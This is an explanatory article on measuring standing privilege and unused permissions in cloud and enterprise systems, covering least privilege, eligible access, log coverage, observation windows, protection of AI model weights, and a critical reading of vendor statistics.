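# Measuring standing privilege and unused permissions in large organizations

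## Permissions, standing access and the principle of least privilege

Standing privilege is power over a computer system that an account holds at all times, whether or not anyone is using it. Unused permissions are rights that an account holds but, according to the system's logs, has never exercised. Large organizations accumulate both. Security teams measure them because anyone who takes over an account can do everything the account is allowed to do, so an unneeded right adds to the harm from a stolen password without benefiting the account's owner. The measurement involves subtracting what accounts actually do from what they are allowed to do, but both are hard to count, and vendors do not agree on the terms.

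### The engineer who changed teams

An identity is any account that can hold access, such as that of an engineer who maintains a company's billing system. Software has identities too. The script that sends out invoices every night runs under its own, called a workload identity. AI agents are a recent addition. Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* includes them with employees and applications as parties whose access a company has to govern, whether they act for a user or on their own.

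A permission is the right of an identity to perform an action on a resource, such as a database or a server. Vendors also call it an entitlement. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses reading and writing as its example of two different permissions. An engineer needs one permission to read the billing database and another to alter it. Cloud platforms divide actions far more finely. Microsoft's 2021 sales paper, *A new approach to achieve least privilege at cloud scale*, put the number of distinct permissions on the main platforms above 40,000.

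Administrators don't grant that many rights one at a time. They write policies, which are rules the system can enforce, each allowing or denying a named action on a named resource. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2022) gives a minimal example from Amazon's cloud service, AWS, in which a policy allows its holder to list the contents of one storage folder. An administrator can attach a policy to a single identity, but more often attaches it to a group, which is a set of identities that all receive the same permissions, or to a role, which is a bundle of permissions that fits a job.

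The US standards agency NIST explains in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* that people inherit permissions with their roles, so administrators don't have to assign each permission to each user. NIST also notes that a role may give someone access to more information than their work requires. Kazdagli and colleagues attribute this excess to group policies, which have to cover whatever any member needs, so every member receives access that only some of the others use.

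In March the engineer moves to the team that builds the company's mobile app. Her new manager requests the app team's role for her, and she gets it within a day because she cannot work without it. The billing role stays on her account. Keeping it breaks nothing, so nobody asks to remove it, and a year later she can still read and alter the billing database.

Microsoft's 2021 paper gives nearly the same account of an operations engineer and a departed contractor, and adds that administrators who revise a role usually add permissions to it instead of redesigning it. Microsoft was selling a remedy, but NIST, which was not, bases its review rule on the same premise that the need for a privilege changes as an organization's work changes. The rule calls for periodic reviews to remove privileges that are no longer needed.

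Access can also grow without any action by its holder. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) recount in *Permissions on the Loose* that in December 2021, AWS mistakenly added the right to read stored files to a ready-made policy for its support service. AWS had meant the policy to show only information about the files. Customers do not control such policies, so a company could end up granting more access without changing its own settings.

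### Least privilege

The engineer's billing role is excessive under the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main argument was that a program with few privileges can do little damage through accident or error. They added that the rule reduces unwanted interactions among privileged programs and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit after a misuse.

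In a case from 2023, Microsoft researchers shared a download link for a single dataset, but the link contained a token that gave anyone who had it full control of an internal storage account. The mistake exposed 38 terabytes of sensitive data. *Reparo* (2026), a paper on generating access policies automatically, uses the case as a motivating example.

Deliberate attacks strengthen the case for least privilege. If someone tricks the engineer into typing her password on a false login page, the intruder gains access to the app's code, which she works on daily, and to the billing database, which she has not opened for a year. Kazdagli and colleagues call permissions like her billing access dormant, meaning that the identity never uses them but an attacker who takes over the identity can. If the engineer herself takes a bribe, the forgotten role gives her access to customer records that her present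 job would not.

Microsoft's 2021 paper describes a breach of this kind at a large US bank in 2019. A hacker got in through a badly configured firewall, then used an AWS role with too many permissions to find and copy the personal data of millions of customers. The bank paid more than $80 million in fines. Amazon's security chief responded that an intruder can reach relatively little when a customer applies least privilege properly. Amazon had an interest in blaming the customer, but the size of the loss did depend on what the role could read, not on the firewall error alone.

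### What removal costs

If the company had removed the engineer's billing role on the day she moved, she would have been locked out three months later when the quarterly accounts failed to close at eleven at night and only she understood the code. Someone would have phoned to complain within minutes. Leaving the role in place by mistake produces no signal. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same asymmetry in the design of protection mechanisms, where an error that refuses access is found quickly and an error that allows it may go unnoticed in normal use. They concluded that systems should refuse access by default. Administrators who want to avoid complaints have an incentive to do the opposite.

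Manuals and standards account for the danger of people lacking access they need. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC*, a manual page for its Azure cloud service, warns administrators that removing role assignments can cause disruption and advises them to understand the impact first. NIST provides for an override that lets designated people bypass access controls in an emergency, such as a threat to human life, and leaves an audit record.

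Kazdagli and colleagues wrote software to cut dormant permissions, but not all of them. They rejected the obvious method of blocking each user from every data store the user has not opened, because administrators could not keep such individual rules up to date as people change teams. They also proposed tolerating a small share of dormant permissions, such as 15 percent, because they thought this would make the resulting groups easier to understand and was unlikely to affect security much. The effect on security depends on which permissions remain, since unused access to payroll matters much more than unused access to old marketing files.

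### Standing, just-in-time and eligible access

A company can reduce the conflict by limiting when access exists. Standing access is access that an identity holds all the time. Just-in-time access starts on request and expires after a limited period. An eligible identity has no standing access to a role but may request it just in time. If the company makes the engineer eligible for the billing role, she can request it on the night the accounts fail, give a reason, pass a second login check and work for a few hours before the access expires. An intruder who steals her password on an ordinary day would have to request billing access, which leaves a record and may require a colleague's approval.

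Microsoft sorts Azure role assignments by whether the holder must take some step before using the role and by whether the assignment has an end date.

| Microsoft's term | Step needed to use the role | End of the assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent active | None | Never |
| Time-bound active | None | On a set date |
| Permanent eligible | Activation | Never |
| Time-bound eligible | Activation | On a set date |

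Permanent active assignments are standing access in the ordinary sense. A time-bound active assignment that ends in two years is little different, so a count that omits it will understate the organization's standing access.

Eligible assignments shorten the time that access is active but do not reduce the number of people who can get it. Microsoft says that permanent and eligible assignments give the same access, and that the only difference is that some people do not need it all the time. A company that converts 100 permanent administrators into eligible ones can report that standing administrators fell from 100 to zero, although the same 100 people can still become administrators the same day. How much safety the company gains depends on the activation step. A colleague who reads each request and sometimes refuses can stop an intruder who already controls an account, but a text box that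 asks for a justification will not.

Software is harder to move off standing access. Azure does not let administrators make applications or other workload identities eligible for roles, because software cannot perform the activation steps. An organization can therefore bring its count of permanent human administrators close to zero while its scripts and servers hold the same permissions at all times. Leaving software out of the count is a large omission, since Microsoft's 2021 paper attributed a sevenfold rise in the number of cloud infrastructure identities to the growth of workload identities.

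### Granted, used and needed

Measurements of excess access involve three quantities, and much of the difficulty in reading published figures comes from confusing them. Granted permissions are those that policies allow. Used permissions are those that appear in the logs during an observation window, often 60 or 90 days. Needed permissions are those an identity requires to do its work. Microsoft calls the difference between granted and used permissions the permissions gap, but least privilege limits granted permissions to those that are needed.

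Write *G*, *U* and *N* for the three sets of permissions that belong to one identity. The unused permissions are those in *G* but not in *U*. The excess permissions, which the company ought to remove, are those in *G* but not in *N*. The two sets differ in both directions:

excess = unused − (granted and needed, but not used) + (used, but not needed)

Suppose the engineer holds 40 permissions and used 10 of them in the past 90 days. Of the 30 unused permissions, she needs five for a yearly task. Of the 10 she used, two let her look things up in the billing database, which she does out of habit and her new job does not require. Her true excess is therefore 30 − 5 + 2, or 27. That is close to the 30 unused permissions, but a company that removed exactly those 30 would break the yearly task and leave her with access to the billing data.

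Logs show which permissions are used and policies show which are granted, but no system records which are needed. For software, researchers can sometimes work out the needed permissions from the source code. Yeboah-Duako and Datta built a tool that does this for small programs on AWS by finding every call a program makes to a cloud service and looking up the permission that call requires. In one application, which manages task lists, five functions share a policy with six permissions on one database table, though each function's code requires only one. The function that lists tasks can also delete them, so an attacker who controlled it could wipe the table. Across 789 applications, they found an average of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 required. Because the tool analyzes code instead of logs, it can find a permission needed only once a year, which a 90-day log window would miss.

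No source code shows what access a person needs, so somebody has to judge it, usually a manager. That is why NIST asks for a review of the reasons behind each privilege. Analysts who don't have such a judgment rely on past use instead. Kazdagli and colleagues, for instance, required their software to preserve each user's access to every data store the user had opened in the past. This rule prevents breakage, but it also treats every past use as a need, including idle browsing and any reading by an intruder.

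### Tier 0 and model weights

Tier 0 is the set of accounts and systems that control every other account. *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin* (Loder, 2017), written by a Microsoft field engineer, defines it to include the domain controllers, which manage the accounts on a Windows network, their administrators, and anyone who can control those indirectly, such as the staff who run the virtual machines that host the controllers. Microsoft now uses the broader term control plane, which also covers network controls and the central systems that enforce access decisions.

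Model weights are a different kind of asset because an outsider can take their whole value by copying a file once. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as a model's learned parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that encode what the model can do. An earlier study by RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, explains why a thief would want them. Producing the weights takes data, expertise and a lot of computing power, with a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Running a stolen copy takes only the computing power to generate answers, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. Prices have changed since 2024, but the large gap between the two costs is what matters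 here. The thief also escapes any restrictions and monitoring the developer applies to its own customers.

A company can change a stolen password or remove a misused role, but neither step affects a file that someone has already copied. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nobody can recall all existing copies of model weights once they are available for public download. That finding concerns deliberate release, but theft is no easier to undo, and the developer may not know who holds the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

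Removing access late therefore does much less to protect model weights than billing records. When the company revokes the engineer's billing role, even late, it protects every record that customers add afterwards, but an AI developer that withdraws an employee's access to a finished model after a year does nothing about a copy the employee made in the sixth month.

RAND's urgent recommendations included reducing the number of people authorized to access model weights. The number who need such access may be small, since RAND observed that most uses of a model do not require freedom to read the full weights. Staff and software can instead work through an interface that resists copying. Weights are also easier to control tightly than know-how because a developer can keep them on a few secured servers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, while research ideas spread through code, documents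 and conversation.

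## How granted permissions are counted and matched against use

A company that wants to reduce access needs to count permissions before it can tell whether the number has fallen. Analysts do this by comparing policies with activity logs. They list the identities, work out which groups and roles each one can draw on, expand the wildcards in the policies, subtract the permissions that other policies deny, and check the logs to see which of the remaining permissions were used. Each step involves choices, so two analysts can publish very different figures for the same company without either making a mistake.

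### From policies to effective permissions

A staff directory is a poor starting point for counting permissions, because roles can far outnumber people. The eight companies that Kazdagli and colleagues studied each had between 13 and 150 users, including software services, but between 90 and 1,792 roles. Some grants do not correspond to any list of people. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* includes "allUsers" among the parties that can hold a role, and a single line of policy granting a role to allUsers opens it to anyone on the internet.

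On many systems, groups can contain other groups. The engineer who moved to the app team might belong to that team's group, which belongs to the engineering group, which belongs to a group for all staff. A policy attached to any of the three applies to her, so the analyst has to follow memberships outward until no new group turns up. Resources can also be nested, and on Google Cloud a resource inherits the policies of whatever contains it. In *Under the hood* (2020), Yadav and Zhang, who worked on Google's own permission analysis, say the process starts with collecting these inherited grants.

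An identity may also be able to assume a role and so take on its permissions for a session. On AWS, a role's trust policy has to name the identities that may do this, so the analyst reads those policies as well. Google Cloud describes how a service account, its term for a workload identity, can impersonate a second one in a different project and continue from there, gaining permissions at each step. Such a chain is a control path, and a count of direct grants leaves out the permissions gained through it.

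Suppose 30 people can assume a role that has 100 permissions. An analyst would count 100 permissions by role or 3,000 by person. The count by role is a fair guide to the work of cleaning up, while the count by person reflects that any of 30 stolen passwords would expose the role. Kazdagli and colleagues counted by user. They checked whether any combination of roles, groups and direct grants connected each user to each data store, and counted each connected pair once, however many routes there were.

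In an AWS policy, an asterisk is a wildcard that stands for any text. Yeboah-Duako and Datta distinguish three widths of wildcard. The entry `dynamodb:Get*` allows every action whose name begins with "Get" in DynamoDB, a database service. The entry `s3:*` allows every action in S3, Amazon's file storage service. An asterisk alone allows every action in every service. To count the permissions such a policy grants, the analyst replaces each wildcard with the actions it matches in the provider's catalogue, which AWS also publishes in machine-readable form.

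The number of permissions counted for a wildcard depends on the catalogue used to expand it. Yeboah-Duako and Datta expanded `s3:*` to 106 actions, while AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* lists about 150. A wildcard policy also grants more over time without anyone editing it, because when Amazon adds an action to S3, everyone who already holds `s3:*` gets it. An asterisk in place of a resource name likewise covers every bucket (S3's top-level container for files) that the company owns now or creates later.

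Some of these permissions will not work, because another policy blocks them. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that when a company sets organization-wide limits, an action must pass both those limits and the user's own policies, and that an explicit denial anywhere overrides every allowance. An administrator can also put a cap, called a permissions boundary, on a single identity. Policies attached to a resource work the other way. For most resources, AWS accepts an allowance in either the identity's policy or the resource's, so a bucket can admit someone whose own account has no mention of it. For access within one account, the calculation is roughly

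effective = (((identity ∩ boundary) ∪ resource) ∩ organization) − denied

where ∩ keeps what appears in both sets and ∪ keeps what appears in either. It is only rough because some identities remain subject to their boundary even when a resource's policy admits them, and because encryption keys have stricter rules.

Ready-made usage reports skip much of this calculation. AWS's "last accessed" report for each identity covers only the policies attached to that identity, directly or through a group. It leaves out organization-wide limits, permissions boundaries and resource policies, so it can list a permission that the organization has blocked or omit a bucket that the identity can open. Google's role analysis ignores access control lists, an older way of granting access to individual resources, and does not analyze conditional grants.

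AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes a paid analyzer that combines all of these policy types and reports which users and roles can reach a given resource. The customer has to choose the resources in advance, and the analyzer does not work for organizations with more than 70,000 users and roles.

### Matching permissions to log entries

Logs record operations and policies grant permissions, and the two do not match one to one. In S3, checking a file's properties and downloading the file are separate operations, but both need `s3:GetObject`. Copying a file is one operation that needs permission to read the original and to write the copy. Downloading an older version of a file needs a different permission from downloading the current one. An analyst who matched operations to permissions by name alone would mark some permissions as unused even though someone relied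 on them daily.

Google matches granted permissions against use once a day. Its system, described by Yadav and Zhang, replays the authorization logs against the latest snapshot of the customer's policies. Comparing use with current policies leaves out permissions that have since been removed. According to an older AWS post, AWS's list of services covers only current permissions, so when an administrator removes a service from a policy, the record of its use also disappears from the list.

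Providers also count some things as use that few people would. AWS's service-level data includes refused attempts. In the older post's example, someone with read-only access tries to delete a bucket, and the time of the failed attempt appears as the last access. AWS directs customers to its full activity log to find out whether a request succeeded. On Google Cloud, opening a virtual machine's settings page counts as using the permission to view those settings. Software can also check which of a list of permissions it holds, and Google counts that check as use of every permission on the list. A script that runs this check daily would make an excessive role look fully used.

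### The unit of counting

In an invented example, a company with 50 buckets gives the script that builds its sales reports a role that allows `s3:*` on all of them. Each night the script reads and writes files in two of the buckets. If `s3:*` is expanded to 106 actions, the share of the role in use is as follows.

| Unit | Granted | Used | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 1 | 1 | 100% |
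| Buckets | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Actions | 106 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Action-bucket pairs | 5,300 | 4 | 0.08% |

A manager could correctly report that the role uses everything it has, and a vendor could correctly report that 99.9 percent of its permissions are unused. The smallest figures are also the least stable. With a catalogue of 150 actions, the share of actions in use falls to 1.3 percent, although the script has not changed. The figure of 5,300 pairs is not exact either, since some S3 actions, such as listing all the buckets in an account, do not apply to any one bucket.

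Analysts often count in whatever unit their data or computing power allows. Kazdagli and colleagues counted whole data stores, because counting directories and tables would have made their optimization too large to solve. Counted this way, the reporting script uses 4 percent of its access. Google compares the number of permissions in a role with the number used, so a permission exercised on one bucket counts as used, however many other buckets the role covers.

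The choice affects what a company decides to remove. If it trims the reporting role to the two actions the script uses but leaves it all 50 buckets, the number of pairs falls from 5,300 to 100, a cut of 98 percent. If it instead keeps all 106 actions but confines the role to two buckets, 212 pairs remain, a cut of 96 percent. The first option cuts more pairs, but an intruder who took over the script could still copy every file the company stores. Under the second, the intruder could do anything to two buckets but couldn't reach the other 48. A company mainly worried about theft learns more from the number of buckets each identity can read than from either percentage.

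The share of permissions in use also depends on how the analyst averages. Suppose 99 employees each use nine of their ten permissions, and the reporting script uses four of its 5,300 pairs. If the analyst pools everything, 895 of 6,290 permissions are in use, or 14 percent. If the analyst averages each identity's share instead, the result is 89 percent. The script holds most of the permissions but is only one of 100 identities, so it dominates the pooled figure and barely affects the average.

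### What the logs leave out

Cloud providers separate management activity, such as creating a bucket or changing a policy, from data activity, such as reading a file or querying a database. They record management activity automatically, but customers usually have to turn on logging for data activity.

| Provider | Management activity | Data activity |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Searchable for 90 days | No log unless the customer turns one on |
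| Google Cloud | Always on, kept 400 days | Off by default, except for the BigQuery database service |
| Azure | Kept 90 days | No log until the customer sets one up |

AWS's *Logging data events* notes that data events are often numerous and cost extra, and an AWS support page confirms that reading a single S3 file counts as one. AWS gives every account a 90-day history, but only of management events. Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends turning on data logs where possible and warns that they can be large. Google keeps management logs for 400 days, according to a setup guide by InventiveHQ. Azure keeps its activity log for 90 days, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage* explains that customers can't search file-storage logs until they choose where to send them.

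Under these defaults, the company's activity log omits most of what the reporting script does, because the script's nightly reads and writes are data events. AWS separately keeps last-accessed data, which goes back at least 400 days for whole services but covers only management operations for individual actions. From that data, the company can learn that the script uses S3 but not that it only reads and writes files. Until the company pays to log data events, it can calculate only the 100 percent figure in the table above. Logging starts only when someone turns it on, so a 90-day measurement isn't available until 90 days later.

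According to AWS, an expected action may be missing from the last-accessed data because the identity has no permission for it or because AWS does not track it. AWS does not track `iam:PassRole`, for example, which lets an identity pass a role to a cloud service. Yeboah-Duako and Datta list it among the permissions that an intruder can use to gain further powers, so a security team would particularly want to know whether it is unused.

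Azure's management log does not usually record reads, so an auditor who looks through Azure settings every day but never changes one may leave no entries. An analyst who measured use from that log alone would conclude that the company's read-only accounts were idle. On Google Cloud, a search may come back empty because the analyst lacks access. According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, the ordinary log-viewing role does not let its holder see the data logs in their default location.

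Google's role analysis uses Google's own authorization records at no extra charge, so it does not depend on logs that the customer has paid to store. The customer still needs data logs to find out which person opened which file.

Sign-in records help identify unused accounts, but they don't go back far. Microsoft says its identity service, Entra, keeps them for seven days on the free plan and 30 days on the main paid plans. On the free plan, an employee on a two-week holiday looks the same as one who has left. Upgrading does not restore older records. If companies arrange it beforehand, they can keep logs for up to 3,650 days on Google Cloud and Azure's management log for up to 12 years.

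Even complete logs can't show who used a shared account. If eight administrators sign in to one account with the same password, the log records one name for all of them, and the company counts one privileged identity instead of eight people. If only one of them ever uses the account, the log can't show which one. Group reports also hide individual use. According to AWS's older post, a group's last-accessed time is the last time any member used the service. One active member in a group of 100 therefore makes the group's permission look used, although the other 99 could lose it without noticing.

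### How long to watch

Some permissions are needed only rarely, so whether the logs show any use depends on the length of the observation window. AWS's unused-access analyzer uses a 90-day window by default, and customers can set it anywhere from 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*. Security Hub, another AWS product, has a fixed 90-day window. Google looks back at most 90 days.

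The simplest model treats use as random, with an average rate of λ uses per year. Divide a window of *T* years into *n* short intervals. The chance of a use in any one interval is about λ*T*/*n*, so the chance of no use in any of them is (1 − λ*T*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

P(no recorded use) = e^(−λ*T*)

For a permission used once a year on average, λ is 1. A 90-day window is 90/365 of a year, so the chance of seeing no use is e^(−0.247), or 78 percent.

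| Average use | 30-day window | 90-day window | 400-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| Four times a year | 72% | 37% | 1% |
| Once a year | 92% | 78% | 33% |
| Once in five years | 98% | 95% | 80% |

Each figure is the chance that a permission someone does use will look unused. Ninety days of logs is adequate for permissions used monthly but not for those used much less often. For a permission used once a year, the analyst would need about three years of logs to bring the chance below 5 percent.

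The model assumes a constant rate of use, but people's work is less regular than that. Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, mention holidays and rarely scheduled jobs as reasons why Google's 90-day window misses permissions that people need. Bursts of use make the problem worse. If an accountant opens the audit archive 12 times a year but always in the same week, the average is monthly and the table gives a 5 percent chance of a miss, when the real chance is closer to that of a permission used once a year.

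A job scheduled for every 31 December will appear in any window of at least a year, so a 400-day window always includes it, whereas the random model gives a 33 percent chance of a miss. A 90-day window includes it only if the review takes place between 31 December and the end of March. A company that reviews access every October with a 90-day window will therefore find the year-end permission unused every time. A 90-day window can also miss quarterly work. A review on 29 December covers the period from 1 October, so it misses both the close on 30 September and the one on 31 December.

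### Two kinds of error

A company that uses logs to decide which permissions to remove can take away access that someone needs, or keep excess access because it looks used. AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information* leaves each customer's administrator to balance accessibility and least privilege.

Even when only a small share of removals are wrong, they can include many of the permissions a role's holder needs. Suppose a role has 1,000 permissions and its holder needs 40 of them, 20 every week and 20 about once a year each. After 90 days, the logs will almost certainly show all the weekly ones but miss about 16 of the yearly ones. The list of unused permissions then has about 976 entries, and the holder does not need 960 of them, so the list is about 98 percent right. An administrator who removed everything on it would take away about 16 of the 40 permissions the holder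 needs. With a 400-day window, the number falls to about seven.

With a longer window, access that people no longer need goes undetected for longer. If the engineer last opened the billing database in March, when she changed teams, a 90-day window shows the access as unused in June, while a 400-day window shows it as used until April of the following year. Occasional lookups out of curiosity can also make unneeded access look used. If she opens the old database about once a year for no good reason, the same formula gives a 22 percent chance that the permission looks used over 90 days and a 67 percent chance over 400. A longer window also delays findings on new grants, because AWS's analyzer evaluates only permissions at least as old as the window. With a 365-day setting, it would have no finding on an excessive role granted ten months ago.

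Google tries to keep the short window and fill its gaps by prediction. Its model learns which permissions people tend to use together, so if many users of A and B also use C, it predicts that someone who has used only A and B will probably need C. To protect customers' privacy, Google first discards patterns of use that are uncommon across its cloud, which probably also removes many of the rare tasks that a 90-day window misses. For software, analysts can avoid the window by inferring which permissions a program needs from its code, as Yeboah-Duako and Datta did.

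A company can also make mistaken removals less disruptive by leaving the holder eligible to request just-in-time access, provided that someone is available to approve the request. A permission that has been removed entirely may take days to restore.

Emergency access needs separate treatment because companies hope never to use it. An account that exists to restore the company's systems after a disaster may go five years without use, and the formula gives an 80 percent chance that even a 400-day window shows nothing. Yadav and Zhang include emergency access among the things anyone building such a system has to provide for. AWS lets customers tag chosen users and roles to exclude them from unused-access findings. However, emergency accounts tend to be among the most powerful a company has, and the tag removes them from the findings entirely. An administrator could lower the number of findings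 by tagging more roles, so the number of excluded identities belongs next to the number of unused permissions in any figure the company publishes.

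## What published studies say about unused permissions

Almost every published figure on unused permissions comes from a company that sells software for finding or removing them. These companies put the unused share at between 92 and 99 percent, but they counted different things, and their customers are not a random sample. The main exception is the study by Yeboah-Duako and Datta, who worked out what 789 small programs needed by reading their source code. Their data also help explain why the averages are so high, because a minority of programs with very broad grants account for nearly all of the total.

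### What the percentages count

For *Identity and Access Management*, published in April 2022, Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team examined 680,000 identities in 18,000 cloud accounts. The accounts belonged to about 200 customers of Prisma Cloud, the company's cloud security product. Unit 42 reported that 99 percent of the identities were "overly permissive", meaning they had at least one permission unused for 60 days. The label applies equally to an engineer who used 39 of her 40 permissions and an administrator who used none of 10,000. The figure shows that almost no identity used all its permissions within 60 days, which would probably be true at a carefully run company too.

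The same researchers published a more useful measure, the share of granted permissions that identities used in 60 days. It ranged from 0.68 to 3.8 percent, depending on the kind of policy. Ready-made policies from the cloud providers granted about 2,320 permissions each on average, while customer-written policies averaged between 491 and 1,317. Identities also used a smaller share of the permissions in ready-made policies. Since 43 percent of the AWS policies and 87 percent of the Azure policies in the sample were ready-made, part of the excess probably came from administrators choosing a convenient policy rather than from forgotten roles.

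Sonrai Security sells a product that blocks unused sensitive permissions, meaning those that allow actions such as destroying data or changing other identities. It found that 92 percent of the identities with access to sensitive permissions had not used them in 90 days. The title of its article, *Why 92% of Cloud Permissions Are Never Used*, wrongly presents this as a share of permissions rather than identities. Sonrai also applied the 92 percent to a typical company's 11,000 identities and concluded that 10,120 of them hold privileges they don't use. That would be right only if all 11,000 held sensitive permissions. If half did, the number would be 5,060.

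Units also change when journalists retell the findings. Microsoft reported in 2023 that workload identities used less than 5 percent of their permissions, but Redmondmag's *Microsoft Suggests Tracking Cloud Permissions in 2023 Report* said that less than 5 percent of workload identities were in use. Veza, which sells software that maps who can access what, announced that 0.01 percent of machine identities control 80 percent of all cloud permissions. Help Net Security's *Non-human identities push identity security into uncharted territory* said that these identities control 80 percent of cloud resources. The two claims differ because one identity could hold thousands of permissions on a single server.

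### Microsoft's 1 percent and 2 percent

Microsoft published three reports while it was selling a tool for managing cloud permissions. Its *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) used data from risk assessments at more than 150 organizations and found that over 90 percent of identities used less than 5 percent of their permissions. Microsoft shortened this to "95% of permissions are unused", which doesn't follow, because the finding doesn't show how many permissions the remaining identities held or used.

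Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* covers more than 500 assessments, in which identities used 1 percent of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities that the company's tool discovered in customers' clouds during 2023, and reports that identities used 2 percent of their permissions.

In the 2024 report, Microsoft writes of "51,000 permissions granted to those identities", which must be the number of different permissions that the cloud providers offer. If it were the number of grants, there would be only one for every 4,100 identities, yet Microsoft also says that more than half of the identities are "super identities", which can use every permission on every resource. In 2023, Microsoft wrote of over 40,000 permissions "that can be granted", which fits this reading. It did not publish how many grants the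 209 million identities hold, which a reader would need to know to check the 2 percent.

The company also described the rise from 40,000 to 51,000 as a 22 percent increase, but the increase is 27.5 percent. The difference of 11,000 is 22 percent of the later figure.

A catalogue of this size keeps the share of permissions used low whatever people do. An administrator who has every permission and used 500 of them in a quarter would have used 1.25 percent of a catalogue of 40,000, or 0.98 percent after the catalogue grew to 51,000. When over half of all identities have every permission, the average mostly reflects how many administrators there are and how many permissions the providers offer.

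The change from 1 to 2 percent is not evidence of a trend. Because of rounding, the true figures could be 1.4 and 1.6 percent, or 0.6 and 2.4 percent. The samples also differ, since the first consists of risk assessments and the second of customers' clouds. The 2021 report has no comparable number.

The reported share of inactive workload identities seems to depend heavily on the sample. Microsoft put it at more than 40 percent in 2021, more than 80 percent in 2023 and 40 percent in 2024, and attributed the 2024 drop to its own tool. Customers may have removed inactive identities, but the share would also fall from 80 to 40 percent if customers with 80 inactive identities out of 100 added 100 active ones without removing any.

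Sysdig, another seller of cloud security software, reported a change in the opposite direction at about the same time. Its customers used 10 percent of their permissions in one year's report and 2 percent in the next, which Sysdig presented as a worsening trend. If activity stayed the same, the number of permissions granted would have to grow fivefold in a year to produce that drop. A change in Sysdig's customers or its method is a more likely cause.

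### Accounts that nobody uses

Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) is the largest study of people's access to ordinary business applications, as opposed to cloud infrastructure. Oso, which sells software that controls what users and AI agents may do, worked on it with Cyera, a data security company. They analyzed 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers, an average of 1,500 each. Workers used 4 percent of these permissions in 90 days.

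In an earlier version of the report, Oso defined a permission as an action on a type of resource, so someone who may read 500 sales records and reads one of them has used 100 percent of that permission. Even with this generous way of counting, workers used 4 percent of their permissions. Oso measured records separately and found that workers opened 9 percent of the sensitive data they could reach.

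Most of the gap between granted and used permissions comes from people who took no action in an application. Oso found that in most applications, only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes the other 96 as having active credentials but never opening the system. The active workers used 17 percent of their permissions.

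These figures don't match if everyone holds the same number of permissions. In that case, if 4 percent of workers use 17 percent of their permissions, the total used is 0.04 × 0.17, or about 0.7 percent. For the total to reach 4 percent, the active workers would have to hold about 24 percent of all permissions, roughly seven times as many each as the inactive ones. That is possible, because an application's heaviest users are often its administrators. The phrase "most applications" may also leave out a few, such as email, that everybody uses. Neither company has published the calculation.

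On either reading, a company could raise the share of its permissions in use from 4 to 17 percent by closing unused accounts, without changing access for anyone who uses the application.

Other vendors also find many unused accounts, although the share depends on what they count as an account. Security Boulevard's *Analysis Uncovers Raft of Identity Issues in the Cloud* (2024) reports that Sonrai found 61 percent of cloud identities were unused. Machines made up 81 percent of all identities and 88 percent of the unused ones, so about 66 percent of machine identities were unused, compared with 39 percent of human ones.

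Veza classed 38 percent of accounts as dormant, meaning inactive for at least 90 days. Veza counted accounts in the central systems employees sign in through, while Oso counted use of each application. An employee who signs in every morning but never opens the sales database is active in Veza's count and inactive in Oso's.

Veza's reports also show how much one vendor's figures can change between editions. In its first report, in 2024, Veza found roughly 1,400 permissions per employee. In the 2026 edition, published in December 2025, the average was 96,000 per identity, 69 times as many. Access does not grow that fast, so Veza probably changed what it counted or whose permissions it included.

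The later average also depends on who is counted. According to Help Net Security, Veza counted 230 billion permissions and 3.8 million dormant accounts, which were 38 percent of all accounts. That implies about 10 million accounts, with an average of 23,000 permissions each. An average of 96,000 requires dividing the permissions among a group of about 2.4 million.

Three other figures are identical in the two reports: 16.5 percent of permissions belong to inactive or deactivated users, there are 17 machine identities for every human, and 13 percent of users lack a second login check. Veza may have measured all three again and found the same results, but it seems more likely that it reused the old figures.

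### What programs need, according to their code

Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied programs for AWS Lambda, a service that runs short pieces of code, called functions, whenever something triggers them. They did not rely on vendors or logs. An application usually consists of several functions, each with permissions that its developer lists in a configuration file.

The PrivLess study started with 167,290 GitHub projects labeled "serverless". Keeping only those with at least ten stars and the right kind of configuration file left 3,363 applications, of which 2,553 ran on AWS. The PrivLess tool could read the three most common programming languages, which covered 2,244 of the AWS applications. Only 886 of those included a function with a stated policy, and the analysis failed on 97 of them, leaving 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

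PrivLess finds the AWS calls in each function's code and looks up the permission each call requires. No provider publishes a complete table matching calls to permissions, so Yeboah-Duako and Datta built one by combining six sources, including Amazon's reference documents and the names of the calls, and giving more weight to the more reliable sources.

The tool then removes from the list any permission that the developer never granted, on the assumption that the application works as written. It also adds back a granted permission for which it found no call if the function uses the same service, no other function in the application appears to need the permission, and the permission would not let a read-only function change data. Adding these permissions back lowers the measured excess, even though some of them may be unnecessary.

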